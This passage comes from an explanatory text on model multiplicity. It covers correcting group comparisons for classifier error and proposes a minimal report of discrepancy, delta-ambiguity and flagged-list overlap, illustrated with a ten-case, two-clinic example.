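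Comparisons between groups also work if the model's errors are unrelated to the groups. If 20% of one newspaper's reports and 30% of another's are critical, the model will flag about 20% and 26.9%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6.9, and dividing by 0.6875 restores it. The researcher doesn't need to know how often equally good models disagree about individual reports.

This fails if recall or specificity differs between the newspapers. That is why two almost equally accurate annotators in Yang and Wang's simulated drug trial gave very different estimates. Comparing the estimates would show that at least one was wrong, but working out which to correct, and by how much, would require a sample of correctly labelled cases from each group.

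A disagreement report also adds little when accuracy is high enough to rule out much disagreement, provided that positives aren't rare and no group has a much higher error rate. The same is true when people review every case and the model only sets the order.

### A minimal report

For other uses, a short report could accompany accuracy, precision and recall. The table shows such a report for the ten-case example, with M1 as the deployed model. Suppose the developer produced the other four models by retraining on bootstrap samples, and that cases 1, 2, 6, 8 and 9 come from clinic A and the rest from clinic B.

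| Item | All ten cases | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of M1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Error tolerance | 0 points, on accuracy over all ten cases | – | – |
| How the developer produced the models | Retraining on bootstrap samples | – | – |
| Models trained and kept, including M1 | 5 trained, 5 kept | – | – |
| Discrepancy | At least 40% | At least 60% | At least 60% |
| Delta-ambiguity at a threshold of 0.3 | 40% | 60% | 20% |
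| Smallest overlap between M1's flagged list and a competitor's | At most 2 of 4 cases | – | – |

M1 is equally accurate at both clinics, but three of clinic A's five cases are highly contested, compared with one at clinic B. Discrepancy doesn't show this difference because it is measured from only the competing model that disagrees most with M1 at each clinic, which is M4 at clinic A and M5 at clinic B. Over both clinics together, neither model differs from M1 on more than four predictions, so overall discrepancy is lower than at either clinic. With only five cases per clinic, one case changes each clinic's figures by 20 percentage points, so a real report would need far more cases to support conclusions about a clinic.

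The overlap row matters most when positives are rare. Here 40% of cases are positive, so the developer could leave the row out. If M1 were used to select people for fraud investigation, it would be the most important row, because it shows that switching to another equally accurate model could replace half the people investigated.

The words "at least" are needed because retraining finds only some of the competing models, so the true discrepancy may be higher and the smallest overlap may be smaller. Delta-ambiguity could be too high or too low, so the developer should state it as an estimate. A report of no disagreement should also give the number of models compared. If 50 independently retrained models all agree about a patient, it is still plausible that up to about 6% of the models the same process could produce would disagree.
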